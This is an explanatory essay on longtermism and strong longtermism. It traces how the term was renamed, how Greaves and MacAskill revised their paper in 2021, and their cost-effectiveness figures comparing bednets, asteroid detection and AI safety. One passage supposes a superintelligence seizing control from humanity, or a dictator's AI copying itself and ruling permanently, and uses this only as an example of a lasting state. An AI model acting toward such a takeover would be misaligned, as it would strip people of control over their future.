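# Strong longtermism and the weaker thesis of What We Owe the Future: how the two claims are related

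## How did "longtermism" come to name the weaker of two views?

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism is the more demanding view that it is *the* key moral priority.

The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill developed both views. Greaves was the founding director of the university's Global Priorities Institute, which studies how to do the most good with limited resources. MacAskill, a senior research fellow there, co-founded effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to find out how best to help others. Greaves and MacAskill released "The Case for Strong Longtermism" as a working paper in September 2019 and revised it in June 2021. It is now a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). MacAskill alone wrote *What We Owe the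 Future* (2022), a book for general readers that argues only for the weaker view.

Anyone who accepts the strong view must accept the weaker one, since the top priority is also a key priority, but the reverse does not hold. In these informal versions, the only difference is between "a" and "the", which is easily lost. In the blurb for a later edition of *What We Owe the Future*, the thesis is that influencing the distant future is "our time's key moral priority", which most readers would take for the strong view.

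Thornley's *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, distinguishes two versions of strong longtermism. The axiological version is about how good the available actions are, and the deontic version is about what we ought to do. MacAskill describes a person who thinks that ten dollars would do more good spent on bednets than on a trip to the cinema, but that it is permissible to go to the cinema. Such a person could accept the axiological version, agreeing that the best actions are those that most help the far future, and still reject the deontic version by denying any duty to choose them.

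Both versions judge actions *ex ante*, on the information available when someone decides. A household that buys fire insurance and never has a fire may still have chosen well. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) allow that ex ante value may be expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, but they do not make this part of the thesis. The "ought" likewise depends on what the person deciding should believe at the time.

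### The strong view had the name first

Before 2017, people who wanted the long-run future to go well had no name for their position. They were usually called "people interested in x-risk reduction", according to MacAskill (2019) in *'Longtermism'*, a post on the effective altruism movement's online forum. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. MacAskill thought the phrase clumsy and negative. It could also include someone who worked on extinction risk purely for the sake of people now alive, which could make sense if the risk this century is high and we can do a lot about it. And it could leave out someone who cared a great deal about the far future but worked on changing a society's values or political institutions before these become fixed.

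Toby Ord, who was then writing a book on existential risk, and Joe Carlsmith began discussing a better term. In October 2017 MacAskill proposed "longtermism", which he defined as the strong view that effects on the very long-run future are "the most important determinant of the value of our actions today". Two months later Greaves and MacAskill (2017), in *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, adopted almost the same definition, hyphenated the word, and described the view as very popular among effective altruists.

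Later accounts simplify this history. Steele (2022), in *'Longtermism'*, writes that MacAskill coined the name in 2017 for the idea that affecting the long-run future is "a key moral priority", but MacAskill settled on that wording only four years later. Jon Behar also pointed out, in a comment on the 2019 post, that writers on investment and corporate governance already used "long-termism" in their own sense.

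The 2017 definition also had a technical flaw. Suppose that two grants would each improve the far future by 1,000 units, and that one also does ten units of good this decade while the other does five. Nearly all the value of each grant lies in the far future, so the definition is satisfied. But the grants differ only in what they do this decade, so a donor choosing between them should study short-run effects. MacAskill described this problem in general terms in the 2019 post. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues 2019) had already changed "value" to "differences in value", which avoids the problem, but it still used "longtermism", without a qualifier, for the strong view.

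### The renaming of July 2019

In a post of 25 July 2019, MacAskill wanted "longtermism", with no modifier, to mean an ethical view "particularly concerned with ensuring long-run outcomes go well". In 2017 he had defined it as the view that long-run outcomes are what we should be *most* concerned about, which he now called "strong longtermism". He suggested "very strong longtermism" for the view that long-run outcomes are of overwhelming importance. He thought the title of Nick Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, hinted at this last view, but that the dissertation's main thesis was closer to strong longtermism.

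He gave two reasons. First, he guessed that most people would find the weaker idea attractive, whereas the stronger one is widely regarded as unintuitive, "including even by proponents of the view". Second, he wrote that if the wider public came to see the long-run future as one important priority and acted on that, "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve", even if few people ranked it first.

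He supported this by comparison with environmentalists, who claim that protecting the environment is important, and feminists, who claim that upholding women's rights is important. Neither group has to claim that its cause always comes first. The philosophies he could think of that do make such a claim were totalitarian Marxism and fascism, which he did not want to emulate. A commenter named Linch gave utilitarianism, consequentialism and Christianity as more respectable examples. The reply is fair, but claims about what matters most, though ordinary among ethical theories and religions, are rarer among broad social movements, and MacAskill was plainly hoping for a broad social movement.

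Both reasons concern how people would receive the idea and what they would then do. Neither is a reason to think the strong view is false, and in the same post MacAskill reported that he and Greaves were working on a paper that set out precise versions of it. The second reason is a forecast, and he offered no evidence for it. The forecast would be wrong if people who accepted the weaker view did very little about it.

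### The minimal definition and its critics

Having moved the word, MacAskill had to say what it now meant. Ord suggested doing without a real definition and simply describing longtermism as a philosophy "especially concerned with improving the long-term future", much as people speak of environmentalism. MacAskill saw the attraction, since a loose term can adapt to later times. But he had watched people confuse effective altruism with utilitarianism for want of an early definition, and he feared that an undefined "longtermism" would drift back to the strong view or the very strong one. He therefore proposed a minimal definition with three clauses, here slightly reworded:

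1. People who live in the future matter morally just as much as people alive now.
2. Society currently favours people alive now over people who will live later.
3. We should act to correct this, and help to make the long-run future go well.

Greaves had suggested a different definition, which MacAskill paraphrased as the view that the intrinsic value of an outcome is the same whenever it occurs. Longtermism would then be a claim about value alone, and whether anyone can do much about the far future would be left to research. MacAskill found this definition too broad because a person could accept it, conclude that we can't influence the far future, and change nothing. He wanted a word that would lead more people to act. Holly Elmore's position was close to that person's. Elmore agreed that when someone lives is morally arbitrary, declined the label "longtermist" only because of doubts about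 tractability, and proposed "temporal cosmopolitanism" as a name for the claim about value.

Michael Plant found a second problem with Greaves's definition. Necessitarians hold that the only people who matter are those who will exist whatever we do, which in practice means people alive now. They do not discount anyone for living later, so the definition would count them as longtermists even though they care about almost nobody in the far future. MacAskill agreed, and at first thought this was also a problem for the first clause of his own definition. His third clause excludes necessitarians, because they see no need to correct society's preference for the present.

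The first clause drew the most objections in the comments under MacAskill's post. Larks had met people, even at effective altruism events, who gave future generations no weight, and thought that anyone who cared about the indefinite future with a modest discount was a longtermist by comparison. Haydn Belfield, who worked on existential risk, was not sure that people in the future matter "just as much" and would have accepted a clause saying only that they matter. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the clause was stronger than the word needed and was somewhat hesitant to endorse longtermism defined that way. Denkenberger, who had calculated how much to spend on defence against asteroids and comets, objected that the amount reaches trillions of dollars when one counts hundreds of future generations, and keeps rising as one counts more.

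MacAskill replied on 31 July that he meant the clause as a claim about whole worlds. On this claim, if a population's members were moved around in time and each person's wellbeing stayed the same, the result would be just as good. This allows for special duties to one's children or one's own society, and for spending some money on oneself. Denkenberger later accepted that this explanation largely met the worry about cost. The claim does rule out pure time discounting, which gives welfare less weight just because it comes later.

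MacAskill wanted to exclude it because of what discounting does over long periods. He noted that economists typically assume a rate of about 1.5% a year, which gives a person living *t* years from now a weight of 1/1.015^*t*. That weight is about 23% after a century, one part in 1,700 after five centuries and roughly one part in three million after a thousand years. Someone who discounts at this rate can sincerely say that people a billion years from now matter and still ignore them in every decision. MacAskill could find no non-arbitrary stopping point between that position and equal weight, so he kept equal weight.

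This is a good argument against Belfield's wording, but it has less force against milder forms of discounting. Wei Dai described one, drawn from work on comparing infinite amounts of value, under which a person a billion years away counts for almost as much as a person today, and asked why a definition should exclude it. MacAskill also cited a survey he and Aron Vallinder had run among Americans with university degrees, which he read as showing that the equal-weight claim had broad appeal. David Moss doubted that the answers meant much, because few people like to say that some people matter less than others. He and a colleague had found quite different results.

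The second clause is a claim about how society behaves now, so longtermism would become false as soon as society cared enough about the future. MacAskill noticed this and welcomed it, since the doctrine would stop being true "exactly when it is no longer needed". Cotton-Barratt worried that if longtermism is partly a complaint about society, nobody can describe a society that has fully adopted it, because longtermism would be false in that society. He suggested saying instead that very long-term effects "should be a significant part of our decisions", without mentioning what society already does.

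One commenter, ishaan, worried about how people would use the new definition in arguments. Faced with doubts about a particular project for influencing the far future, they might retreat to the easily defended claim that future people matter equally, then carry on as if they had answered the doubts.

### The wording of November 2021

The renaming took hold slowly, even in the work of the people who proposed it. Greaves and MacAskill used the new names in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* in September 2019, where they accepted "longtermism" and said they would "go further". But in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2020), fifteen months after the post, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues still defined "longtermism" as the strong view. The older usage still appears occasionally, as when Greaves and Tarsney shorten "strong longtermism" to "longtermism" in the opening sentence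 of *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*.

In November 2021 MacAskill added a note at the top of his post saying that, "after many discussions", he had settled on the definition he would use in *What We Owe the Future*, with "a key moral priority" for longtermism and "*the* key moral priority" for strong longtermism. Shortly before the book came out, Publishers Weekly asked him to define longtermism, and he repeated the weaker definition (*Future People Count*, 2022).

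Only something like the third of the three 2019 clauses is left. The equal-weight clause has gone, so someone who discounts the future mildly, as Wei Dai does, can now be a longtermist. An economist who discounts at 1.5% probably still cannot, but now because the far future is worth too little at that rate to be a key priority. Elmore's doubts about tractability also still rule out being a longtermist, since it makes little sense to prioritize something one cannot affect. The new wording adds a ranking that the minimal definition lacked. Since 2021 a longtermist has had to place the future among the most important things to work on, rather than just think that society should do better by it, as in 2019. MacAskill did not say how many other things could be equally important.

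The definition also drops the clause about society, and so avoids the odd result that longtermism becomes false once everyone acts on it. A trace of the clause remains in the words "of our time", since a priority of our time need not be a priority of every time. *Longtermism*, on MacAskill's website, more plainly defines the view as holding that "we should be doing much more to protect future generations", which is again a comparison with what society does now.

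## What does "The Case for Strong Longtermism" claim, and what did the 2021 revision change?

Greaves and MacAskill replaced their definition of strong longtermism in June 2021, five months before MacAskill settled on a definition of longtermism. The original definition, from September 2019, has two forms. The axiological form is the claim that in "a wide class of decision situations" the best option belongs to "a fairly small subset" of options, those with the best effects on the very long-run future. The deontic form is the same claim about the option one ought to choose. The definition doesn't specify the size of the subset, but their argument for it uses the options that achieve at least nine-tenths of the largest far-future improvement available.

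The definition of June 2021 covers only "the most important decision situations facing agents today". Axiological strong longtermism (ASL) now makes two claims about them, here slightly reworded:

1. Any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future.
2. Any option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

### Fewer decisions, a stronger claim about each

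In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill thought that strong longtermism probably held for many kinds of decision. One of their examples was Sophie, a grantmaker comparing two deworming programmes. The first treats more children per dollar, while the second works in a country with faster economic growth, where the children's later gains in income would compound more. These longer-term effects could make the second programme the better choice, although they admitted that this example covered decades rather than millennia.

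Sophie does not appear in the 2021 version. In that version, Greaves and MacAskill defend ASL for three decisions: how a society should spend money when it can choose any cause, how an individual should do the same, and which career an individual should choose. They would count the thesis as true even if it held for no other decisions. They now call it "possible, but far from obvious" that far-future effects also dominate a much wider class of decisions, such as whether to have a child. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley word the claim more loosely in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, where they apply it to "many situations".

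The 2021 revision added the claim about the size of far-future benefits. Suppose that a vaccination programme does 100 units of good this century and one unit afterwards, and that no alternative does better in either period. This decision fits the 2019 definition, because the programme is best both overall and for the far future, but it doesn't fit the 2021 definition, because nearly all of the programme's value comes in the near future.

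The phrase "most important" risks some circularity. Greaves and MacAskill say that the three decisions are among the most important because we can influence the far future through them. Someone who doubts that influence doesn't have this reason for ranking them so high, though most people would put unrestricted spending and career choice near the top of their lists anyway.

The Global Priorities Institute (2021) announced the revision on 9 August and listed four main changes: the new definitions, more detail on opportunities to reduce existential risk, and new sections on cluelessness and on fanaticism. The central example in 2019 was Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 to give to any cause. In 2021 it is a whole society, and Shivani comes in later. The same announcement included a new paper by David Thorstad, *The Scope of Longtermism*. It argued that the options strong longtermism requires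 are rare and that the thesis often fails for choices within a single cause area, which is compatible with the narrower definition.

### "Simply ignore"

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when we evaluate actions, we can at first often "simply ignore" everything that happens in the next 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects are "little more than tie-breakers". Critics objected in 2020 that this lets people disregard the suffering of everyone now alive, or even add to it, as long as they don't believe they are making an existential catastrophe more likely. The critics added that this neglect would never end, because there will always be a next thousand years.

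The thesis does not imply this reading, though the sentences invite it. If two grants would do equal good in the far future and one injures a thousand people this year, the other grant is better. The thesis does imply that a large enough gain in the far future can outweigh a serious harm now, at least when we are ranking outcomes by their value. Whether anyone may then do the harm is a question for the deontic version. The worry about endless neglect is weaker, because strong longtermism could stop being true in the future. The 2019 examples depend on events that could happen in the next century or two, such as the creation of a world government, and in a footnote Greaves and MacAskill allow that strong longtermism is less likely to be true of decisions that people faced 100 or 1,000 years ago.

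The 2021 revision changed the tone of this passage more than its content. Greaves and MacAskill dropped the words "ignore" and "tie-breakers", suggested a boundary of just 100 years, and added that they do not think near-future benefits are "small in any absolute sense". But their method is much the same, since they still start by looking at far-future effects alone to pick out the best options.

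### The benefit ratio

The 2021 argument rests on comparing the greatest far-future benefit that a society could get from some sum of money, without doing net harm in the near future, with the greatest near-future benefit it could get from the same sum. Greaves and MacAskill use expected benefits and measure both against wasting the money. If the first benefit divided by the second, *n*, is large, then what they call the benefit ratio (BR) holds.

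ASL follows from BR with a little algebra. Let *N* be the greatest near-future benefit available, and suppose that *n* is 10, so that some option offers a far-future benefit of 10*N*. Any option within 10% of the best overall is then worth at least 9*N* in total. At most *N* of this comes in the near future, so at least 8*N* comes in the far future. The option therefore does at least eight times as much good in the far future as in the near future, and it achieves at least 80% of the greatest far-future benefit. The 80% figure holds only if we set aside options that do net harm in the near future, since such an option might do even more for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill consider this restriction innocuous.

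To estimate near-future benefits, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper bound on what money can do in the near future, though they allow that something more speculative might do better. They leave out work on factory farming to avoid comparing species, and they also leave out any long-run effects of the bednets.

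### How many people, and can we affect them?

The far-future side depends on the expected number of future people. If humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with ten billion lives per century, there will be 10^14 future lives. If biological humans settle the solar system, a conservative estimate is 10^27, and if they settle the Milky Way, it is 10^36. The largest scenarios account for most of the expected number, even if they are very unlikely. A 0.01% probability of settling the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives.

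Greaves and MacAskill put the expected number of future beings at 10^24 or more, and think it would be unreasonable to go lower. But they recognize that a case built only on this number would depend on tiny probabilities of very speculative events, so they repeat their calculations with 10^18 and 10^14. The lowest estimate leaves out the possibility of space settlement or conscious computers.

The large number of future people matters only if we can predictably affect them. The effects of most actions seem to fade, and in 2019 Greaves and MacAskill called this possibility, the "washing-out hypothesis", the most serious objection to their view. They answer it with the idea of a persistent state (an "attractor state" in the 2019 version), a condition in which the world would stay for an extremely long time. If the world may soon settle into one of two such states, one much better than the other,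 and we can change the odds, the effects of doing so would last. Extinction is the clearest persistent state. Humanity's survival is another, since we can expect to last a long time if we get through the present dangers.

The paper's other examples involve artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every domain. Such a system might seize control from humanity, or a dictator might use one to take over the world and then leave it in charge, with the dictator's goals built in. In either case, the system could copy itself and rule for as long as civilisation lasts.

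The AI examples matter because some people don't think extinction would be so great a loss. On "person-affecting" views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody is worse off for never having existed. In the AI scenarios, there may be a vast population whatever we do, and our actions affect how well those beings live. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think their argument works on most theories of population ethics.

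The argument for strong longtermism does not work with pure time discounting. The 2019 version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism" illustrates this with a constant population that lasts for ever and a discount rate of 1% a year. On those assumptions, all the wellbeing after the first century is worth a little over half as much as the wellbeing in the first century. (The paper gives the figure as a third, which is closer to the later wellbeing's share of the total.)

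### The AI calculation, and how it can fail

Expert surveys tended to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at between 1% and 10%. Greaves and MacAskill assume only 0.1% over the coming century. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes, which would reduce the risk by 0.1% × 1%, or one in 100,000. Since $1 billion is ten million lots of $100, each $100 reduces the risk by one in 10^12. With the lowest estimate of 10^14 future lives, $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives, which is 4,000 times as much as $100 spent on bednets.

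The paper also includes a case in which the argument fails. The estimate of 10^14 lives stays the same, but the risk from AI is only 0.001%, and spending $1 billion reduces that risk by only 0.001% of its size. The absolute reduction is then one in 10^10, or one in 10^17 for each $100, which is equivalent to saving 0.001 lives. Spending the same $100 on bednets would save 25 times as many.

The table shows lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100. Greaves and MacAskill give the pessimistic result only for 10^14 lives, and the other two figures in that row follow from the same assumptions.

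| Use of $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, near-future benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| AI safety, main assumptions | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| AI safety, pessimistic assumptions | 10 million | 10 | 0.001 |

The asteroid figures have the best scientific support. The chance that an asteroid more than 10 km across hits Earth in the next century is about one in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would reduce that chance by 5%. Detection would then lower the risk of extinction by one in 300 billion, for at most $1.2 billion. Per dollar, this would do more good than bednets if we expect 10^18 future lives, but far less if we expect 10^14, the lowest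 estimate. On that estimate, pandemic preparedness also falls slightly short of bednets.

So anyone who accepts only the lowest estimate has to rely on the case for AI safety, where Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge having no hard quantitative evidence on cost-effectiveness. Surveys lend some support to their figure for the risk, but the figure for what $1 billion would achieve is their own judgment. That second figure could be almost 4,000 times too high and AI safety would still beat bednets, if the other assumptions are unchanged. A sceptic who thinks that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe may believe the figure is off by even more than that.

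The figures also reflect how little anyone was spending. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk, spent less than $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects.

### From what is best to what we ought to do

MacAskill's cinema-goer could accept ASL and still deny any duty to act on it. Most people believe we are sometimes permitted to do less good than we could, and philosophers call such permissions prerogatives. Most people also accept side-constraints, which forbid certain acts, such as torture, even when those acts would do more good.

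Deontic strong longtermism (DSL) holds that in the most important decisions one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future, and one that does much more good then than in the near future. To get there from ASL, Greaves and MacAskill use what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument:

1. One ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies, and the prerogatives involved are comparatively minor.
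2. The most important decisions facing people today meet these conditions.
3. So in these decisions one ought to choose a near-best option.

If ASL is also true, the near-best options are those that do most for the far future, and DSL follows.

Greaves and MacAskill support the opening premise by pointing out that people in wartime lose many of their ordinary prerogatives, such as the freedom to buy luxuries or to live with their families. The premise is weaker than its 2019 counterpart, which held that very high stakes tend to outweigh both constraints and prerogatives, so that one should do whatever is best. The 2021 argument applies only where there are no serious constraints.

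Greaves and MacAskill reject the charge that strong longtermism could justify atrocities. They think that even if the French Revolution had good long-term effects, those effects did not justify the guillotine, because constraints against such acts may be absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always some other way to achieve a similar long-term good. The second reason is a generalisation about history that allows exceptions, so their answer depends mostly on the constraints. ASL offers no substitute for readers who do not already believe in strong constraints.

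The premise about today's decisions is easiest to accept when someone has already set money aside for good causes and is deciding where to give it. It is harder to accept when they are deciding how much to give in total, because the argument might seem to demand almost everything. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is a limit to how much sacrifice morality can require, rich societies and most people in them are nowhere near it. They claim that the stakes are high enough "at least" on the two larger population estimates, so the case for DSL is weaker than the case for ASL for anyone who accepts only the smallest estimate, 10^14.

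Some philosophers reject the argument because they think tiny expected benefits to a great many people cannot create a duty that overrides a large benefit to one person. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people sometimes have a duty to vote, or had a duty to fight in the Second World War, although the expected benefit to any other individual was tiny. They concede that these examples may differ in a relevant way, because nobody in them gives up a chance to save many identified people. But the objection does not clearly favour bednets. As they noted in 2019, distributors hand out many hundreds of nets for each life saved, so each recipient also has only a tiny chance of being the one who benefits.

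### The weak points that the authors concede

In the 2021 conclusion, Greaves and MacAskill name three weak points in the case for ASL: the cost-effectiveness numbers, cluelessness and fanaticism. The 2019 version ends without such a list.

The 2020 critics had also complained that the argument compares careful measurements of bednets with invented figures for AI. In the 2021 revision, Greaves and MacAskill express "some sympathy" for the objection that their probabilities are arbitrary. They still call the assumptions in their pessimistic case unreasonable, though they note that the issue is contentious. Their fallback is that if no current project beats bednets, but research would probably find one that does, a society could fund that research or invest its money until a good opportunity comes.

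Cluelessness is the worry that we have no idea how our actions will affect the far future, even in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. They might have spread Christianity by force, because speeding up the scientific revolution would never have occurred to them. We may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a decision can be reasonable given what people know at the time, even if they would decide differently with more knowledge.

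A harder version starts from the idea that a reasonable person need not have a precise probability for something like an AI catastrophe, only a range. If the range is so wide that AI safety beats bednets at one end and loses at the other, ASL is "at least not determinately true". Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range includes their pessimistic case, but they admit this is less clear than the claim that nobody should adopt the pessimistic figures outright.

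Fanaticism is the willingness to give up a certain good for a minute chance of an enormous one. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for sure or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^18. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one. Greaves and MacAskill think fanaticism is one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They tentatively side with expected value because the alternatives also have strange results. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that any theory that avoids fanaticism and ranks options consistently must, in some cases, rank a gamble above one with a very slightly lower chance of success, no matter how much larger the second gamble's prize is.

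The problem of fanaticism is worse for individuals than for societies. On the AI figures, a society that spends $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People routinely take precautions against smaller risks, such as the one-in-a-million chance of dying on a 35-mile cycle ride. A donor who gives $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance, and it is difficult to think of ordinary decisions that depend on a probability that small. Greaves and MacAskill accept that someone who worries about fanaticism could be a strong longtermist about public spending but not about private donations. Shivani, the main example in the 2019 version, is a private donor, so the worry applies more strongly to her case.

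### The published chapter

Later revisions kept the informal definition. Greaves and Tarsney quote it from a 2023 version in the same words as in 2021: "impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today". The chapter published in 2025 keeps the title "The Case for Strong Longtermism" and still argues for both the axiological and the deontic thesis. In the abstract for the whole volume, Greaves and colleagues define longtermism in the weaker way and leave open whether readers should accept any version of it.

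## How much weaker is the thesis of What We Owe the Future?

MacAskill opens the first chapter of *What We Owe the Future* with three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. He concludes that the long-term future should be one of our key moral priorities, and thinks taking the premises seriously "amounts to a moral revolution".

To support the first premise, MacAskill imagines dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail, where the pieces will later cut a child. The reason to clear up the glass is the same whether the child is cut in a week or in a century. The example suggests that people count equally whenever they live, but MacAskill's argument requires only his weaker claim that future people "matter significantly". He accepts that we may give extra weight to family, friends and fellow citizens, and that we may owe something to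 people who have benefited us, which future people mostly have not done.

The second premise is about how many people could live in the future. If humanity lasts a million years, like a typical mammal species, and the population stays at its present size, about 80 trillion people are still to come, or ten thousand for each person now alive. That is slightly below the lowest estimate in the 2021 paper. MacAskill adds that humanity could last much longer. Even a 10% chance of surviving for 500 million years would give it a life expectancy of over 50 million years.

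To support the third premise, he points out that we already affect the distant future. Carbon dioxide levels will take hundreds of thousands of years to return to normal, and if emissions follow a fairly moderate path, the sea will be ten to twenty metres higher in ten thousand years. He also argues that people alive today have unusual influence, which is why he calls the future a priority "of our time". If the world economy grew by 2% a year for ten thousand years, it would become 10^86 times larger, but there are fewer than 10^67 atoms within ten thousand light years of Earth. So the present period of rapid change must be short, and what we do during it may decide how civilisation settles afterwards.

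The main text of the chapter doesn't mention strong longtermism. Before the book came out, MacAskill wrote in an online discussion that he was not "defending or promoting" the strong view in it. The chapter also has no equivalent of the paper's comparison with bednets. The nearest thing is a passage that only compares ways of helping the future with each other. In it, MacAskill uses clean energy as a baseline for judging other longtermist work. He thinks that moral change, AI governance, preventing engineered pandemics and avoiding technological stagnation are all at least as important as clean energy, and often far more neglected.

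### From three premises to a "key priority"

In a journal review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) objects that the book's conclusion does not follow from its premises. Plant argues that philosophers also matter, that there could be many of them, and that we can make their lives go better, yet nobody would conclude that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. The same argument would work for almost any group, so nearly everything would be a key priority and the term would mean nothing. Plant adds that MacAskill neither defines "key priority" nor compares longtermism with a rival such as global poverty.

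A longtermist who published a reply to the review disagreed with most of it but allowed that this might be a fair criticism of the book. The longtermist recalled MacAskill leaving open what share of resources should go to the future, and suspected that MacAskill had been vague on purpose.

MacAskill could answer part of the objection with his figures, since nobody expects philosophers to outnumber everyone else by ten thousand to one. But large numbers aren't enough to make the future a key priority. Even if there are ten thousand future people for each of us, we may be able to help them only slightly, and with enormous effort. MacAskill also has to show that working to help them does a lot of good compared with other things we could do. Greaves and MacAskill make this comparison in their paper, so in this respect they argue more fully for the strong thesis than MacAskill does for the weaker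 one in his opening chapter.

### Does the strong thesis imply the weaker one?

The informal versions of strong longtermism imply the weaker thesis of *What We Owe the Future*. It is less clear that axiological strong longtermism (ASL), the paper's technical thesis about the value of our options, implies that the future is a moral priority at all.

One gap is between value and duty. Greaves and MacAskill stress that ASL "makes only comparative claims" about how much good different options do. Someone could accept these claims and still think that our most urgent moral task is to stop committing injustices, whether or not this produces the most good. DSL, the thesis about what we ought to do, narrows this gap, but reaching it requires accepting the stakes-sensitivity argument as well as ASL.

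The other gap is that ASL is about what to do with the next sum of money, given what the world already spends. Suppose that another $1 billion a year for AI safety would do thousands of times as much good as spending it on bednets, and that any money beyond that would achieve nothing. ASL would be true today but would stop being true once a single rich donor had given that amount, which is about 0.001% of the world's annual output. We could reasonably call this donation the best thing anyone could do right now, but it would be odd to call a problem that one donor could solve a key moral priority of our time.

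Most people who accept ASL don't think the opportunities are so limited, so in practice they also accept the weaker thesis. But they accept it because of a belief about how quickly the opportunities would run out, which is not part of ASL.

### What would turn the weaker thesis into the strong one?

MacAskill listed the additional assumptions in a comment of 31 July 2019 under his post on the word "longtermism". Two are normative, namely agent-neutral consequentialism and expected utility theory. Agent-neutral consequentialism is the view that everyone should bring about the best outcome, with no special concern for their own children or projects. Expected utility theory is the view that we should weigh each possible outcome by its probability. The other two assumptions are factual claims that the future is big and that we can affect it. He wrote that anyone who adds all four is "led to strong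 or very strong longtermism".

MacAskill's list of assumptions is slightly too short because he was adding them to his 2019 definition, which already included equal weight for people at all times. The 2021 definition needs equal weight, or something close to it, as a fifth assumption. The list also needs to specify how much we can affect the future, because in the paper's pessimistic case for AI safety, the future is big and we can affect it, but bednets still do more good.

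In the book, MacAskill accepts most of the assumptions on the list. His second and third premises state that the future is big and that we can affect it. He calculates humanity's life expectancy by weighting long futures by their probability, the kind of reasoning expected utility theory requires. His broken bottle example, in which a child's injury matters equally whenever it happens, supports giving equal weight to present and future people. He leaves out consequentialism, since he allows partiality and reciprocity to count.

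ASL does not depend on consequentialism, however, because it leaves open what we must do. Partiality towards people alive today might still defeat the argument if it gave their interests enough extra weight, but Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible version would. A reader who accepts the book's reasoning therefore needs little more than the paper's cost-effectiveness estimates to reach ASL.

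In the book, MacAskill defends a more definite view of population ethics than the paper needs. Plant reports that he adopts a "critical level" view, on which adding a person makes the world better only if their wellbeing is above a threshold. MacAskill's threshold is low but positive, so in practice his view is almost the same as the Total View, on which the value of an outcome is the total wellbeing in it and every additional happy life is an improvement. The paper's case for AI safety does not depend on the Total View.

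Many people find the Total View hard to accept. They share the intuition of neutrality, the idea that it is good to make people happy but neither good nor bad to make more happy people. Plant thinks this is a severe challenge to longtermism, because whether most people in the far future ever exist depends on what we do. The published reply cites a passage in which MacAskill says that people with this intuition should care more about how good the future is than about how long it lasts. They would still have reason to prevent a permanent dictatorship. In the discussion that followed, Plant agreed that the intuition weakens the case for longtermism without removing it.

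Plant also doubts the third premise. MacAskill's longest historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might not have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant finds it hard to believe that slavery would have lasted for ever, and notes that even if the abolitionists ended it 300 years early, that is a short time compared with the million years in the book's subtitle. According to the reply, earlier generations had no way of destroying humanity and we do, so their failure to shape the far future is weak evidence about our own chances. This is persuasive about extinction, but less so about moral values, which people have always been able to influence.

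Both doubts also apply to the strong thesis. Someone who thinks that hypothetical people do not count, or that our influence soon fades, has little reason to make the far future a priority, let alone the top one.

### A case in which the two theses come apart

Greaves and MacAskill estimate the value of spending on healthcare systems to prevent pandemics. They put the risk that a pandemic causes human extinction in the next century at about one in 22,000, and assume that $250 billion would reduce this risk by 1%. The spending would then lower the risk of extinction by one in 2.2 million, or about 1.8 × 10^-16 per $100. If we expect 10^14 future lives, each $100 saves the equivalent of 0.018 lives, which they round to 0.02, compared with 0.025 lives for each $100 spent on bednets.

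Suppose this were the best we could do for the far future. ASL would be false, because the best use of money would be bednets, whose benefits are in the near future. But pandemic prevention would still do about three-quarters as much good as one of the most effective charities known, and far more than most of what governments and donors pay for, so it would be natural to call it a key priority.

The benefits of better healthcare for people alive today strengthen the case for this spending but do not support ASL. Suppose they are worth another 0.01 lives per $100. Pandemic prevention would then do more good overall than bednets (0.028 lives per $100 versus 0.025), but only about two-thirds of its value would lie in the far future, which is less than ASL requires.

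Whether the weaker thesis survives depends on what "priority" means, and Plant complains that MacAskill never defined it. A strict maximiser would give every dollar to bednets until they became less effective, which the paper assumes would not happen even if donors spent very large sums. The maximiser would therefore not count a second-best option as a priority. Most people use the word more loosely, and think a government can have several priorities even though one of them must do the most good per dollar.

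On the same population estimate, and with the pessimistic assumptions, AI safety does 4% as much good as bednets, and asteroid detection does about 0.1% as much. If these were our best opportunities, the far future would not be a key priority in any ordinary sense of the term.

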